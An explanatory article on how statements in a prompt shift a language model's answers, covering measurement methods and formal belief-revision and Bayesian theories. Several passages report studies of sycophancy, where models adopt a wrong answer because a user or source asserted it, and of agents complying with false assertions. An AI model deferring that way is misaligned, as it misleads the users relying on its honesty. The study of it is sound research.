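# How statements in a prompt change what a language model believes and says

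## What counts as a model's belief, and how a change in it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, from which it learns facts that it can later reproduce without looking them up, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge because they are stored in the network's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed after training, but the prompt changes from one use to the next. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, and it may contain a question, earlier conversation, documents from a search tool and instructions from the company that runs the service.

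A knowledge conflict occurs when a prompt contradicts a model's parametric knowledge. For example, a user's message or a retrieved web page may contain the claim that Australia's capital is Sydney. The model may keep its old answer or adopt the new one, or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers may shift without changing what it writes. A model has to accept some statements in its prompt to use corrections or recent news, but it would repeat users' errors if it accepted all of them. The conflicting statement is an assertion, which presents something as true, rather than an instruction, which tells the model how to answer.

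Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from the interpretationist view, on which a system has a belief if assuming that it does predicts its actions well enough. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose argument is summarised in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), require more. They want whatever plays the part of belief to tend to be right (accuracy), be logically consistent (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and drive what the model does (use). Experimenters mostly leave the question open and use "belief" as shorthand for whatever they record as the model's acceptance of a claim, which may be a probability, a stated view, an action or a pattern in the network's internal signals. These measures do not always agree, so a report that a model "changed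 its belief" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure changed.

### From a prompt to an answer

The software that runs a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network's layers turn each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, and at the end of the prompt the last layer outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens; at temperature 1, the draw uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

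Each of these probabilities is conditional on all the text so far. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of the probability on Canberra. If a sentence saying that Sydney is the capital comes first, the same weights process a different input and produce a different output. Because the weights haven't changed, removing the sentence also removes its effect. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes prompting this way, as conditioning a predictive model in the sense of probability theory.

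Mathematically, context can resemble a change of weights. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, a list of worked examples in the prompt has exactly the same effect as one step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the underlying result to later layers and to every position in the text, and checked it on small linear regression tasks. This weight change is a way of describing a single computation, and the model's stored weights stay the same. The regression tasks also have little in common with weighing a sentence about Sydney, so the equivalence does not predict how much an assertion will change an answer.

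A base model is a network that has only learned to predict text. Developers then put it through post-training, which rewards the kind of replies they want from an assistant and can change how the model responds to what users say. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt.

### Evidence, instruction or role

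Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then asks what the capital is, and the model answers "Sydney". At least three processes could have produced this answer.

The model may have treated the assertion as evidence. People say true things more often than false ones, so a claim that Sydney is the capital is weak evidence that it is. If the model treats the claim this way, its answer should shift more when the source seems more reliable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong option, and told the model how often the source had been right before. The models adopted the wrong option more often as the stated track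 record improved.

The model may also have been following an instruction. An assertion can imply a request to work from a premise, and post-training rewards models for doing what users ask. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) compared doubtful claims that came up in conversation with similar claims contained in a request, as when a doctor who has misread the symptoms asks for a report that justifies sending the patient home. All 18 models tested went along with the claims more when they were part of a request. Sometimes that is the right response, as when a student wants help defending school uniforms in a debate and hasn't asked for the model's opinion.

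A narrower version of this account holds that the model agrees to please the person who will read the reply. Shapira's team tested this by telling the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The false claim influenced the models about equally in both conditions. This is evidence against the narrower version, but weaker than it may seem. The team told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score, and a trained habit of deferring to users might operate no matter who reads the answer.

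The remaining possibility is that the model was playing a role and continued the text accordingly. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that everything a dialogue agent produces is role-play, and Marks and colleagues treat the helpful assistant itself as a character whose lines the network predicts. A model asked to speak as Aristotle will say that the sun goes round the earth. An unexplained assertion can also set up a role, though less openly. A text in which a false statement goes unchallenged looks like fiction, an exam question with a counterfactual premise, or a chat between people who share a mistake, and the likely continuation of each treats the statement as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures. It stayed in character in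 every reply to their identity questions, while its internal representation of what is true changed little.

The three accounts predict different answers to later questions. If the model took the sentence about Sydney as evidence, the effect should spread to related matters, such as where parliament sits, and persist when the task changes. If it was obeying the prompt, the effect should end when a new request no longer depends on the premise. If it was playing a role, the effect should end when the scene does. A single reply may result partly from all three, so one changed answer is weak evidence for any of them.

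### Answer probabilities and log odds

The most direct way to measure a model's belief is to read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions, ended the prompt with "Answer:" and recorded the probability of each option letter as the next token. For Qwen3 models in thinking mode, they first told the model to reason about the options without committing to one, then inserted that reasoning before "Answer:" and recorded the probabilities. They could access the GPT-4o models only through OpenAI's interface, which limited them to the 20 most probable tokens.

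Answers often run to several tokens. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens to get the probability of the whole phrase. Long or rare phrases come out low on this reckoning whatever the model has learned about them, so it helps to work with ratios. The log odds of two claims are

log odds = ln [ P(Canberra | prompt) / P(Sydney | prompt) ]

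with zero for a tie and a positive number when Canberra leads. The effect of an assertion is then a subtraction:

log-odds update = (log odds with the assertion) − (log odds without it)

A handicap that weighs on a long name equally in both prompts cancels out.

Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, and that can rise for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, "Sydney" may become more probable because the word has just appeared. A claim's probability can also be split among several phrasings. Imran's group say they do not know whether these probabilities track the belief states that guide a model's actions.

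### The persuasion score

Log odds compare two claims at a time. To express the movement of a whole distribution in one number, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined the persuasion score of a context c for a question q about some person, place or thing:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over every answer a. Each term takes the logarithm of the factor by which the context changed that answer's probability, weighted by the new probability. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero when the context changes nothing. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. Li's team use the same divergence with base-2 logarithms, which give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

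In an invented example, a model spreads its probability over three candidates for the capital of Australia. Two prompts each contain the claim that the capital is Sydney, one stated mildly and the other forcefully.

| Invented figures | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Odds, Canberra to Sydney | Log odds | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 5.33 | 1.67 | – |
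| Mild assertion | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.19 nats |
| Forceful assertion | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.66 nats |

For the mild assertion, the sum is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.80) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.15), or −0.206 + 0.392, which comes to 0.19. Melbourne adds nothing because its probability did not change. The model's credence, its degree of belief expressed as a probability, has shifted a good deal, but Canberra is still the most probable answer. For the forceful assertion, the same calculation gives −0.294 + 0.953 = 0.66, and the top two answers have changed places.

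Before the assertion, the odds of Canberra over Sydney are 0.80/0.15 = 5.33. If the assertion divides those odds by a factor k, Sydney leads only when 5.33/k is below 1, so k has to exceed 5.33. On the log scale, the assertion has to subtract more than 1.67. The mild assertion divides the odds by 3.9, which is too little to produce the swap, while the forceful one divides them by 11.6, which is enough. If the model treats the assertion purely as evidence, k is the likelihood ratio, so for Sydney to lead, a speaker would have to be more than 5.3 times as likely to make this statement if Sydney were the capital as if Canberra were.

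An assertion can therefore change a model's credence in a claim without changing how the model ranks competing claims. Whether the ranking changes depends heavily on the starting margin. If the model had started at 0.60 for Canberra and 0.35 for Sydney, odds of only 1.7, the mild assertion would have changed its answer too. The number of changed answers in a study thus depends both on how strong the assertions were and on how weakly the models held their earlier beliefs.

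The persuasion score has the opposite defect, because it measures how far the distribution moved but not in which direction. A prompt that correctly asserted Canberra and raised its probability to 0.99, leaving 0.005 for each rival, would score 0.18 nats, almost the same as the mild push towards Sydney. The log odds or the ranking is also needed to tell whether a model moved away from the correct answer. Li's team pair the divergence with the change in the negative log likelihood of the correct answer, −log₂ P(correct), which rises when an assertion lowers the model's confidence in that answer and falls when it raises it.

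### Susceptibility, and whether the scores measure what they should

Some questions are easier to sway than others. Du and colleagues capture this with the susceptibility score, the average persuasion score over contexts, each weighted by its probability:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

The mutual information between context and answer is the amount by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. It ranges from zero, when the context makes no difference, to the entropy of the answers (their total uncertainty), when the context fully determines the answer.

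In the formal definition, the baseline p(a | q) is an average over contexts, whereas the Canberra figures, like Li's measurements, use the bare question as the baseline. If the mild and the forceful assertion were the only two contexts, and equally common, their average score would be 0.42 nats against the bare question but only 0.03 against the pooled distribution (0.425, 0.525, 0.05). The second score is so low because both assertions push the model towards Sydney, so knowing which one it has read does little to predict its answer. Under the formal definition, a low susceptibility score can therefore mean either that no context moves the model or that all of them move it the same way.

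Du's group validated both scores on six models from Pythia, a family of open base models. The six range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, have no assistant training and did not reason before answering. The researchers took 122 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's university, from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation they collected 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had made up, and wrote 600 context sentences, some plain, some emphatic and some negated. They asked each question in two yes-or-no forms and two open forms.

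If the persuasion score works, contexts whose answer the model adopted should score higher than those that left its original answer in place. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this difference was present and statistically significant for 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions. The missing direction may partly explain why this support is modest, and Du and colleagues suspect that single words such as "not" and "definitely" directly affect the probability of "Yes" and "No". Emphatic wording raised the scores mainly on yes-or-no questions. The results for relevance were much clearer. Contexts that mentioned the entity in question scored higher than contexts that did not for 95 to 100% of open questions and 83 to 100% of yes-or-no questions, depending on the model. The scores were stable across three random samples of contexts and across the two yes-or-no phrasings.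 They varied more between the open phrasings, probably because an unfinished sentence allows more continuations than a question does.

Susceptibility was compared with the memorization ratio. Among conflicts where a model gives either its original answer or the substitute from the context, this ratio is the share in which it keeps the original. Entities with a low ratio varied widely in susceptibility, while those with a high ratio rarely had high susceptibility, so the upper limit of susceptibility fell as the ratio rose. As expected, susceptibility was lower for more familiar entities. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than made-up ones for 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was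 weak (−0.23). The 70-million-parameter model showed no significant difference between real and made-up entities, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real ones.

The researchers based all these figures on the probabilities of the next token alone, because calculating the probability of every possible answer would take a lot of computation. If the old and new answers begin with the same token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" may, the figures can show no change even when the model has switched completely from one to the other.

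### Forced choices and stated degrees of belief

Many studies ask the model to pick an answer and count how often it picks each one. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement before and after some experience, such as a debate. This method works on any system that produces text, but it misses changes too small to reverse the model's choice. Under greedy decoding, for example, it would not detect the effect of the mild assertion about Sydney.

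Counts become more informative when they separate good changes from bad ones. Li's team define two rates, each relative to the answer the model gives to the bare question:

- The rate of keeping a correct answer (PAR⁺) is the probability that the model repeats its original answer, given that this answer was right and the source asserts a wrong one.
- The rate of adopting a correct assertion (SDR⁺) is the probability that the model switches to the asserted answer, given that its original answer was wrong and the source asserts the right one.

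A model that repeats every assertion scores 0 on keeping and 1 on adopting, and one that ignores every assertion scores the reverse. Only a model that scores high on both can be distinguishing good information from bad. But the two rates come from different questions, those the model finds easy and those it finds hard, so high scores on both might partly reflect firm knowledge of the easy questions and ignorance of the hard ones. The rates also allow for a model that switches from its original answer to a third option.

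Asking the model for a number gives a finer measure. Geng and colleagues use a scale from 0 (complete agreement with the opposing statement) to 100 (complete agreement with the supporting one). They subtract the first rating from the second and set the sign so that a positive result means movement away from the initial stance. The formula is undefined for a model that starts at exactly 50, which has no stance to move away from.

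Researchers can also ask a model directly for a probability. The best evidence on how informative the answer is comes from Smolin and Wilder, who gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they made 16 requests, including a plain probability, verbal ratings, yes-or-no decisions and bets at set odds. They then fitted a single hidden number between 0 and 1 to each case. In the most capable models, this number predicted outputs they had held back, and the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of a number inferred from all the other outputs. In weak models, the stated probability was much less predictive.

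*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, however, cites a finding by Freedman and Toni that models' reported credences violate basic axioms of probability. This is compatible with the previous result, since reported probabilities can rank cases correctly even if their scale is off. Smolin and Wilder saw roughly this pattern in weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B. Three framings of the same decision, equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value, produced different thresholds for action, and the threshold was often higher when the decision was framed as a bet. If a small model's stated probability for Canberra drops from 80% to 55%, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The model also produces the number while the assertion is still in its prompt, so the number may itself reflect compliance with the assertion.

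### Actions through tools

An agent is a model that can call tools, for example to search or to make a booking, and its choice of tool can reveal a stance that nobody asked it to state. Geng's team gave models tasks whose options each implied a position and had GPT-5-mini judge which position the action reflected. After debates, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated belief in 24.9% and its behaviour in 40.0%. Behaviour changed less often than stated belief in GPT-5 but more often in Claude Sonnet 4, so measuring behaviour is not simply a stricter test of the same thing.

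A model's actions depend on more than its beliefs. It may accept a claim and still decline to act on it because of a safety rule, or act on a claim it rates unlikely because being wrong would do little harm. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) tested tool-calling agents by having users or tools give them wrong assertions. Watt Tool 70B complied with 47.5% of confident assertions from users, but across models, compliance did not predict how badly the task went. Some agents followed the wrong assertion and still finished the job, while some that seldom complied performed much worse than they had without it. Whether an agent completes a task therefore does not show whether it accepted a false claim.

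### Linear probes

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to measure its beliefs from those instead of from its output. Sturgeon's team fed a model 800 true and 800 false statements, recorded the activations at the final token of each, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. This produced a linear probe, a set of weights that turns a statement's activations into a score, which is higher when they resemble the activations for true statements. To measure a prompt's effect, researchers compare a statement's scores with and without the prompt.

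Raw scores are misleading here because the chat format alone shifts them for every statement. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compare falsehoods a historical figure would have accepted, such as the existence of an aether that carries light, with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. A general upward drift affects both kinds. When comparing training methods, they also rescale the scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

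It is harder to establish what the probe picks up. The same researchers acknowledge that it may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief. A successful probe also does not show that the rest of the network relies on the pattern it has found, a condition Herrmann and Levinstein call "use". The reading can also depend on the role the model is playing. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes factuality scores that flip back and forth as the role changes.

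### Controls

Under any measure, a model's answer may change after an assertion for reasons other than the assertion, and the most neglected of these is chance. With no assertion, two draws from the invented model at temperature 1 disagree with probability 1 − (0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05²), or about 0.34, so about a third of repeated questions would show a "change of belief" due to chance alone. Selecting runs by their first answer makes this problem worse. If researchers select only the runs in which the model first said Canberra, a second run without any assertion would repeat that answer just 80% of the time, so a keeping rate of 0.80 after a false assertion would indicate no effect. Researchers can correct for this by asking the same question repeatedly without the assertion and measuring every effect against the rate at which the answer changes anyway.

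When a model reasons before answering, a sound test has to repeat the reasoning as well as the answer. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then drew several stated probabilities from each chain of reasoning. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between the chains, so ten answers drawn after one chain are far from ten independent measurements.

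Adding irrelevant context to the prompt shows how much of the effect comes from adding any text at all. Du's group used sentences about other entities. Sturgeon's group evoked a persona through a list of biographical facts, then replaced them with neutral facts of the same length and, separately, with facts shuffled in from other personas. For the Canberra question, a stricter control would mention Sydney without asserting anything about the capital, for example by remarking on its opera house. This would separate the effect of the claim about the capital from that of mentioning Sydney.

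Using paraphrases guards against results that depend on one phrase. Li and colleagues chose verbs and sentence frames at random, so a user might "think", "believe" or "reckon" that an answer was right. Models can also favour a particular letter or position in a list, so researchers should rotate the options. When two sources disagree, Li and colleagues present them in both orders. Shapira and colleagues repeat each prompt with the two wrong answers swapped between the user and the other source, so that neither benefits from having the more plausible error.

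Experimenters need to control separately for how plausible the asserted wrong answer is. In the invented model, the odds must shift by a factor of 5.3 for Sydney to overtake Canberra, but by 0.80/0.05 = 16 for Melbourne to do so. A model will therefore seem more resistant if the experimenter asserts a random wrong answer than if they assert the most plausible one. Li's team assert the wrong option to which the model gives the highest probability, or the model's own answer if that is wrong. Shapira's group let another model, Llama 3.3 70B, choose the most tempting wrong answer. This keeps the assertion the same for every model under test, but each model starts with a different margin between the correct answer and the asserted one.

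## Formal theories of how a new statement should change beliefs

Whether a model should change its answer after an assertion depends on how a rational agent would respond to the same words. Belief revision theories describe such an agent as either believing a sentence or not, while Bayesian theories describe it as having a credence between 0 and 1 in each sentence. The two differ most when a statement contradicts something the agent already believes.

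### Belief sets and three ways to change them

The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, K, a collection of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. Because no person or machine has worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, the philosopher Isaac Levi reads K as what the agent is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains.

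If Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X, the agent can change K in three ways:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough to avoid a contradiction.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The agent first stops believing that p is false, then adds p to its beliefs.

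The difficulty is choosing which beliefs to give up. Suppose an agent believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, that parliament sits in the capital, and that parliament sits in Canberra. If it then accepts that the capital is Sydney, it has to give up the first belief and one of the other two, which now put parliament in different cities. Logic alone doesn't determine which. The agent can keep the general rule and conclude that parliament sits in Sydney, or keep the particular fact and conclude that parliament sits outside the capital.

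AGM does not choose between these outcomes. It sets conditions that any reasonable revision should meet, and six of them are basic:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new statement. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what p and its old beliefs imply together. |
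| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing in K, the agent gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | A statement that could be true never leaves the agent contradicting itself. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Wording makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates together require that if q is compatible with K ∗ p, revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then simply adding q. An agent that meets all eight postulates behaves as if it had ranked every possible state of the world by plausibility and, on hearing p, considered only the most plausible states in which p is true.

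Because of Extensionality, emphasis has no effect in AGM. "Sydney is the capital" and "Sydney is definitely the capital" are true in the same circumstances, so the agent must respond to both in the same way.

### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent choose which beliefs to give up by comparing how entrenched they are. One belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. A law of nature, for instance, explains more than a single observation does, so the agent should usually give up the observation first.

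In this ordering, if p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because the agent cannot drop q and keep p. A conjunction must be exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched half. When the agent removes p, it keeps another belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Since "p or q" is equivalent to "if p is false, q is still true", the agent must hold that conditional more firmly than p to keep q.

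Entrenchment is not the same as credence, because the rule for conjunctions makes a conjunction as entrenched as its less entrenched half, while credence in a conjunction can be lower than in either half. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.94 that p and q are both true, 0.02 that only p is, and 0.02 that only q is. Its credence in each is 0.96, but its credence in the conjunction is only 0.94. The same example raises a problem for a simple way of connecting the two families of theory, which says that an agent believes whatever it holds with a credence above, say, 0.95. This agent would believe p and believe q but not believe their conjunction, which violates Closure. Researchers therefore cannot read a model's entrenchment ordering directly from its log odds.

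AGM also gives little guidance on how to obtain the ordering from users, data or experts, which Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, count among the main obstacles to building working systems. Yet the ordering can affect which beliefs remain after a revision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. A list of a model's beliefs before an assertion is therefore not enough to work out what it should believe afterwards.

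### Withdrawing a statement

A retraction calls for contraction, because the speaker takes back a statement without asserting its opposite. In AGM, contraction can only remove sentences. If an agent replaces its belief that Canberra is the capital with the belief that Sydney is, contracting by the new belief removes it but doesn't bring back the old one. To restore the old belief, the agent would need some record of what it gave up and why.

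The most disputed postulate for contraction is Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, which says that removing a belief and then adding it again restores everything lost. This seems less plausible when the source of the belief matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. Recovery implies that the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, though the only evidence for either was the novel.

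### The dispute over Success

The Success postulate requires an agent to believe any statement it uses to revise its beliefs, no matter how well supported its earlier view was. A model that followed this postulate for every assertion in a prompt would repeat whatever users say.

The theory's defenders reply that revision begins only after the agent has decided to trust the statement. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, make this assumption explicit. They say that the agent must have some good reason to prefer the new information to its existing beliefs, and that this policy is "obviously not the right one in every situation". Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, illustrate how much this leaves out. A scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster drops a five-kilogram textbook and a 500-milligram novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them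 land together. She probably won't give up her theory after one trial, though repeated trials might persuade her. Whether she should accept an observation depends on everything she already believes. AGM does not cover that decision, which is most of the problem for a language model reading a doubtful claim.

Credibility-limited revision adds the missing step. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, give the agent a set C of credible sentences and define a new operation:

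K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p is in C, and K ∘ p = K otherwise.

Relative success then replaces success. It requires that the agent either believes p afterwards or has changed none of its beliefs. One way to define C, the set of credible sentences, is to choose some core beliefs and count a sentence as credible unless they imply that it is false. If "Canberra is the capital" is a core belief, the agent will keep it even when told that Sydney is the capital.

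Under this rule, an agent accepts or rejects a statement as a whole. In an example from Hansson's group, the agent would not believe that a living dinosaur exists in Australia, but would readily believe that a tree species from the dinosaurs' time survives there. If a single sentence asserts both, the agent rejects both claims. In selective revision, a related proposal, the agent first extracts the acceptable part of a statement and then revises its beliefs using that part.

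*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) studies an operation that allows an intermediate response to statements with a middle grade of credibility. Such a statement doesn't persuade the agent, but it raises enough doubt that the agent drops its contrary belief. On hearing that Sydney is Australia's capital, the agent would stop believing that the capital is Canberra without coming to believe that it is Sydney. A question that allows only those two answers would hide the agent's indecision.

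In all these versions, C contains sentences, not speakers, so the theory can represent an agent that believes a geographer and ignores a stranger only by using a different C for each speaker. It provides no method for constructing either C.

### Several statements in a row

A conversation contains many assertions, but the basic AGM postulates only weakly constrain a sequence of revisions. They specify what the agent believes after hearing p but not how it ranks the possibilities it now rejects, and that ranking determines how it will respond to the next statement.

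Suppose an agent believes that a museum opens on Mondays (p) and that it charges for entry (q). The agent ranks the four possible states of the world from most to least plausible as pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q. It then hears that the museum is shut on Mondays (¬p), and later that entry is free (¬q). Booth and Chandler (2018), in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, precisely define the main ways to reorder such a ranking.

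In natural revision, the agent moves the most plausible states in which the new statement is true to the top and leaves everything else in its old order. In lexicographic revision, it moves every state in which the statement is true above every state in which it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. Applying each rule twice gives these rankings:

| | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
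|---|---|---|
| At the start | pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q | pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q |
| After hearing ¬p | ¬pq, pq, p¬q, ¬p¬q | ¬pq, ¬p¬q, pq, p¬q |
| After hearing ¬q | p¬q, ¬pq, pq, ¬p¬q | ¬p¬q, p¬q, ¬pq, pq |

After ¬p, both agents put ¬pq first, so both believe that the museum is shut on Mondays and charges for entry. They differ in where they put ¬p¬q. Under natural revision, it stays at the bottom, so when the agent hears that entry is free, the best state with free entry is p¬q. The agent goes back to believing that the museum opens on Mondays, though nobody has said so. Under lexicographic revision, ¬p¬q rose to second place after ¬p, so it comes first when the agent hears that entry is free, and the agent still believes that the museum is shut on Mondays.

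Each result follows from a general property. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) characterizes natural revision by a postulate: if a second statement contradicts what the agent believes after the first, the agent must end up with the beliefs it would have had without hearing the first. Here the agent still believes q after the first revision, so learning ¬q makes it lose the news about Mondays. Under lexicographic revision, the agent instead still believes the earlier statement after hearing the later one, provided the two are compatible. Booth and Chandler call this principle Recalcitrance.

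Both rules satisfy the widely used postulates that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997. These require the agent to keep the relative order of the states in which the new statement is true, and of the states in which it is false. Booth and Meyer show that, of the rules these postulates allow, natural revision changes the ranking least and lexicographic revision changes it most. They recommend a compromise called restrained revision, in which the agent follows natural revision but also breaks ties in favor of the new statement. The museum ranking has no ties, so restrained revision, like natural revision, would bring back the belief that the museum is open on Monday.

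*Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (Liberatore, 2023) argues that whether this is a mistake depends on what the statements mean. A man whose cat has escaped from a railway station hears meowing under a truck, and then learns that his cat is safe in the station office. He should still believe that he heard meowing, because he heard it wherever his cat was. Suppose instead that he glimpsed a shape under the truck and took it for a cat because his own was missing. Once he learns that his cat is in the office, he should no longer be sure that the shape was a cat. The sequence of revisions is the same in both stories, so natural revision drops the earlier belief in both, which is right only in the second.

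Lexicographic revision also has awkward cases. Booth and Chandler describe someone who learns that a woman is a professional archer and then that she missed a target five yards away. The two statements are compatible, so Recalcitrance requires the listener to keep believing that she is a professional, though a sensible listener might well start to doubt it. Before researchers can fault a model for dropping or keeping an earlier assertion, they need to know whether the later one bears on it.

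### Bayes' rule applied to testimony

A Bayesian agent responds to evidence e by moving its credence in p to P(p | e) = P(p and e) / P(e). When somebody denies p, the better evidence to condition on is that the speaker said ¬p, rather than ¬p itself. Friedman and Halpern suggest this approach in a remark about unreliable sensors, where the agent is certain only of the sensor's reading, not of the state of the world it measures. In the same way, a listener can be sure that the speaker said ¬p and still doubt that ¬p is true. Taking ¬p itself as the evidence would reduce the credence in p to zero, and no later application of the rule could raise it. It would also build in an extreme form of the Success postulate.

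The weight of a denial then depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(speaker denies p | p is false) / P(speaker denies p | p is true)

odds of p after the denial = odds of p before it / likelihood ratio

An agent with a credence of 0.9 in p has odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9 in its favor. Suppose a speaker denies p, and that this speaker does so 80% of the time when p is false and 10% of the time when it is true. The likelihood ratio in favor of p being false is then 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the agent's odds fall to 9/8 = 1.125, which is a credence of 1.125/2.125 = 0.53. As with the mild assertion about Sydney, the credence drops a long way, but the agent still favors its original answer. It would switch only if the likelihood ratio were above 9.

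If a speaker answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability r whatever the truth is, the likelihood ratio is r/(1 − r). The speaker can therefore overturn a listener's belief only by being more reliable than the listener is confident. If the listener is 90% confident, the ratio must exceed 9, so r must exceed 0.9. When there are more possible answers, a less reliable speaker can be enough. For example, if a speaker names the right capital of Australia 70% of the time and spreads the errors evenly over five other cities, the speaker would say "Sydney" 70% of the time if Sydney were the capital and 6% of the time if Canberra were. The likelihood ratio for Sydney over Canberra is then 0.70/0.06, or about 11.7. An answer is weaker evidence if it is a common mistake, so if half of the errors landed on Sydney because it is famous, the ratio would drop to 0.70/0.15, or about 4.7.

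Confident wording multiplies the likelihood ratio by a second factor, which is how often the speaker sounds certain in correct denials divided by how often they sound certain in mistaken ones. If the speaker sounds certain in 60% of correct denials and 30% of mistaken ones, the factor is 2, so sounding certain doubles the likelihood ratio. If the speaker sounds certain equally often in both cases, the factor is 1 and the agent should ignore the tone. If the speaker sounds certain more often when mistaken, the factor is below 1 and sounding certain should make the denial less persuasive.

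Repeating a statement usually adds little evidence, because people who have made a mistake tend to repeat it. If a speaker would repeat a correct denial 95% of the time and a mistaken one 90% of the time, the second denial multiplies the odds that the denial is correct by only 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. A denial from another speaker who is equally reliable and makes errors independently multiplies them by 8. Two people who read the same web page provide evidence closer to that of one speaker than of two independent speakers. Repetition counts for more if something happened in between that would have exposed an error. If the speaker has gone to check, and would then repeat a mistaken denial only half the time, the factor is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, which is enough to reverse the order.

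| What the agent hears (invented figures) | Likelihood ratio | Credence in p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.90 |
| One denial, ignoring its wording | 8 | 0.53 |
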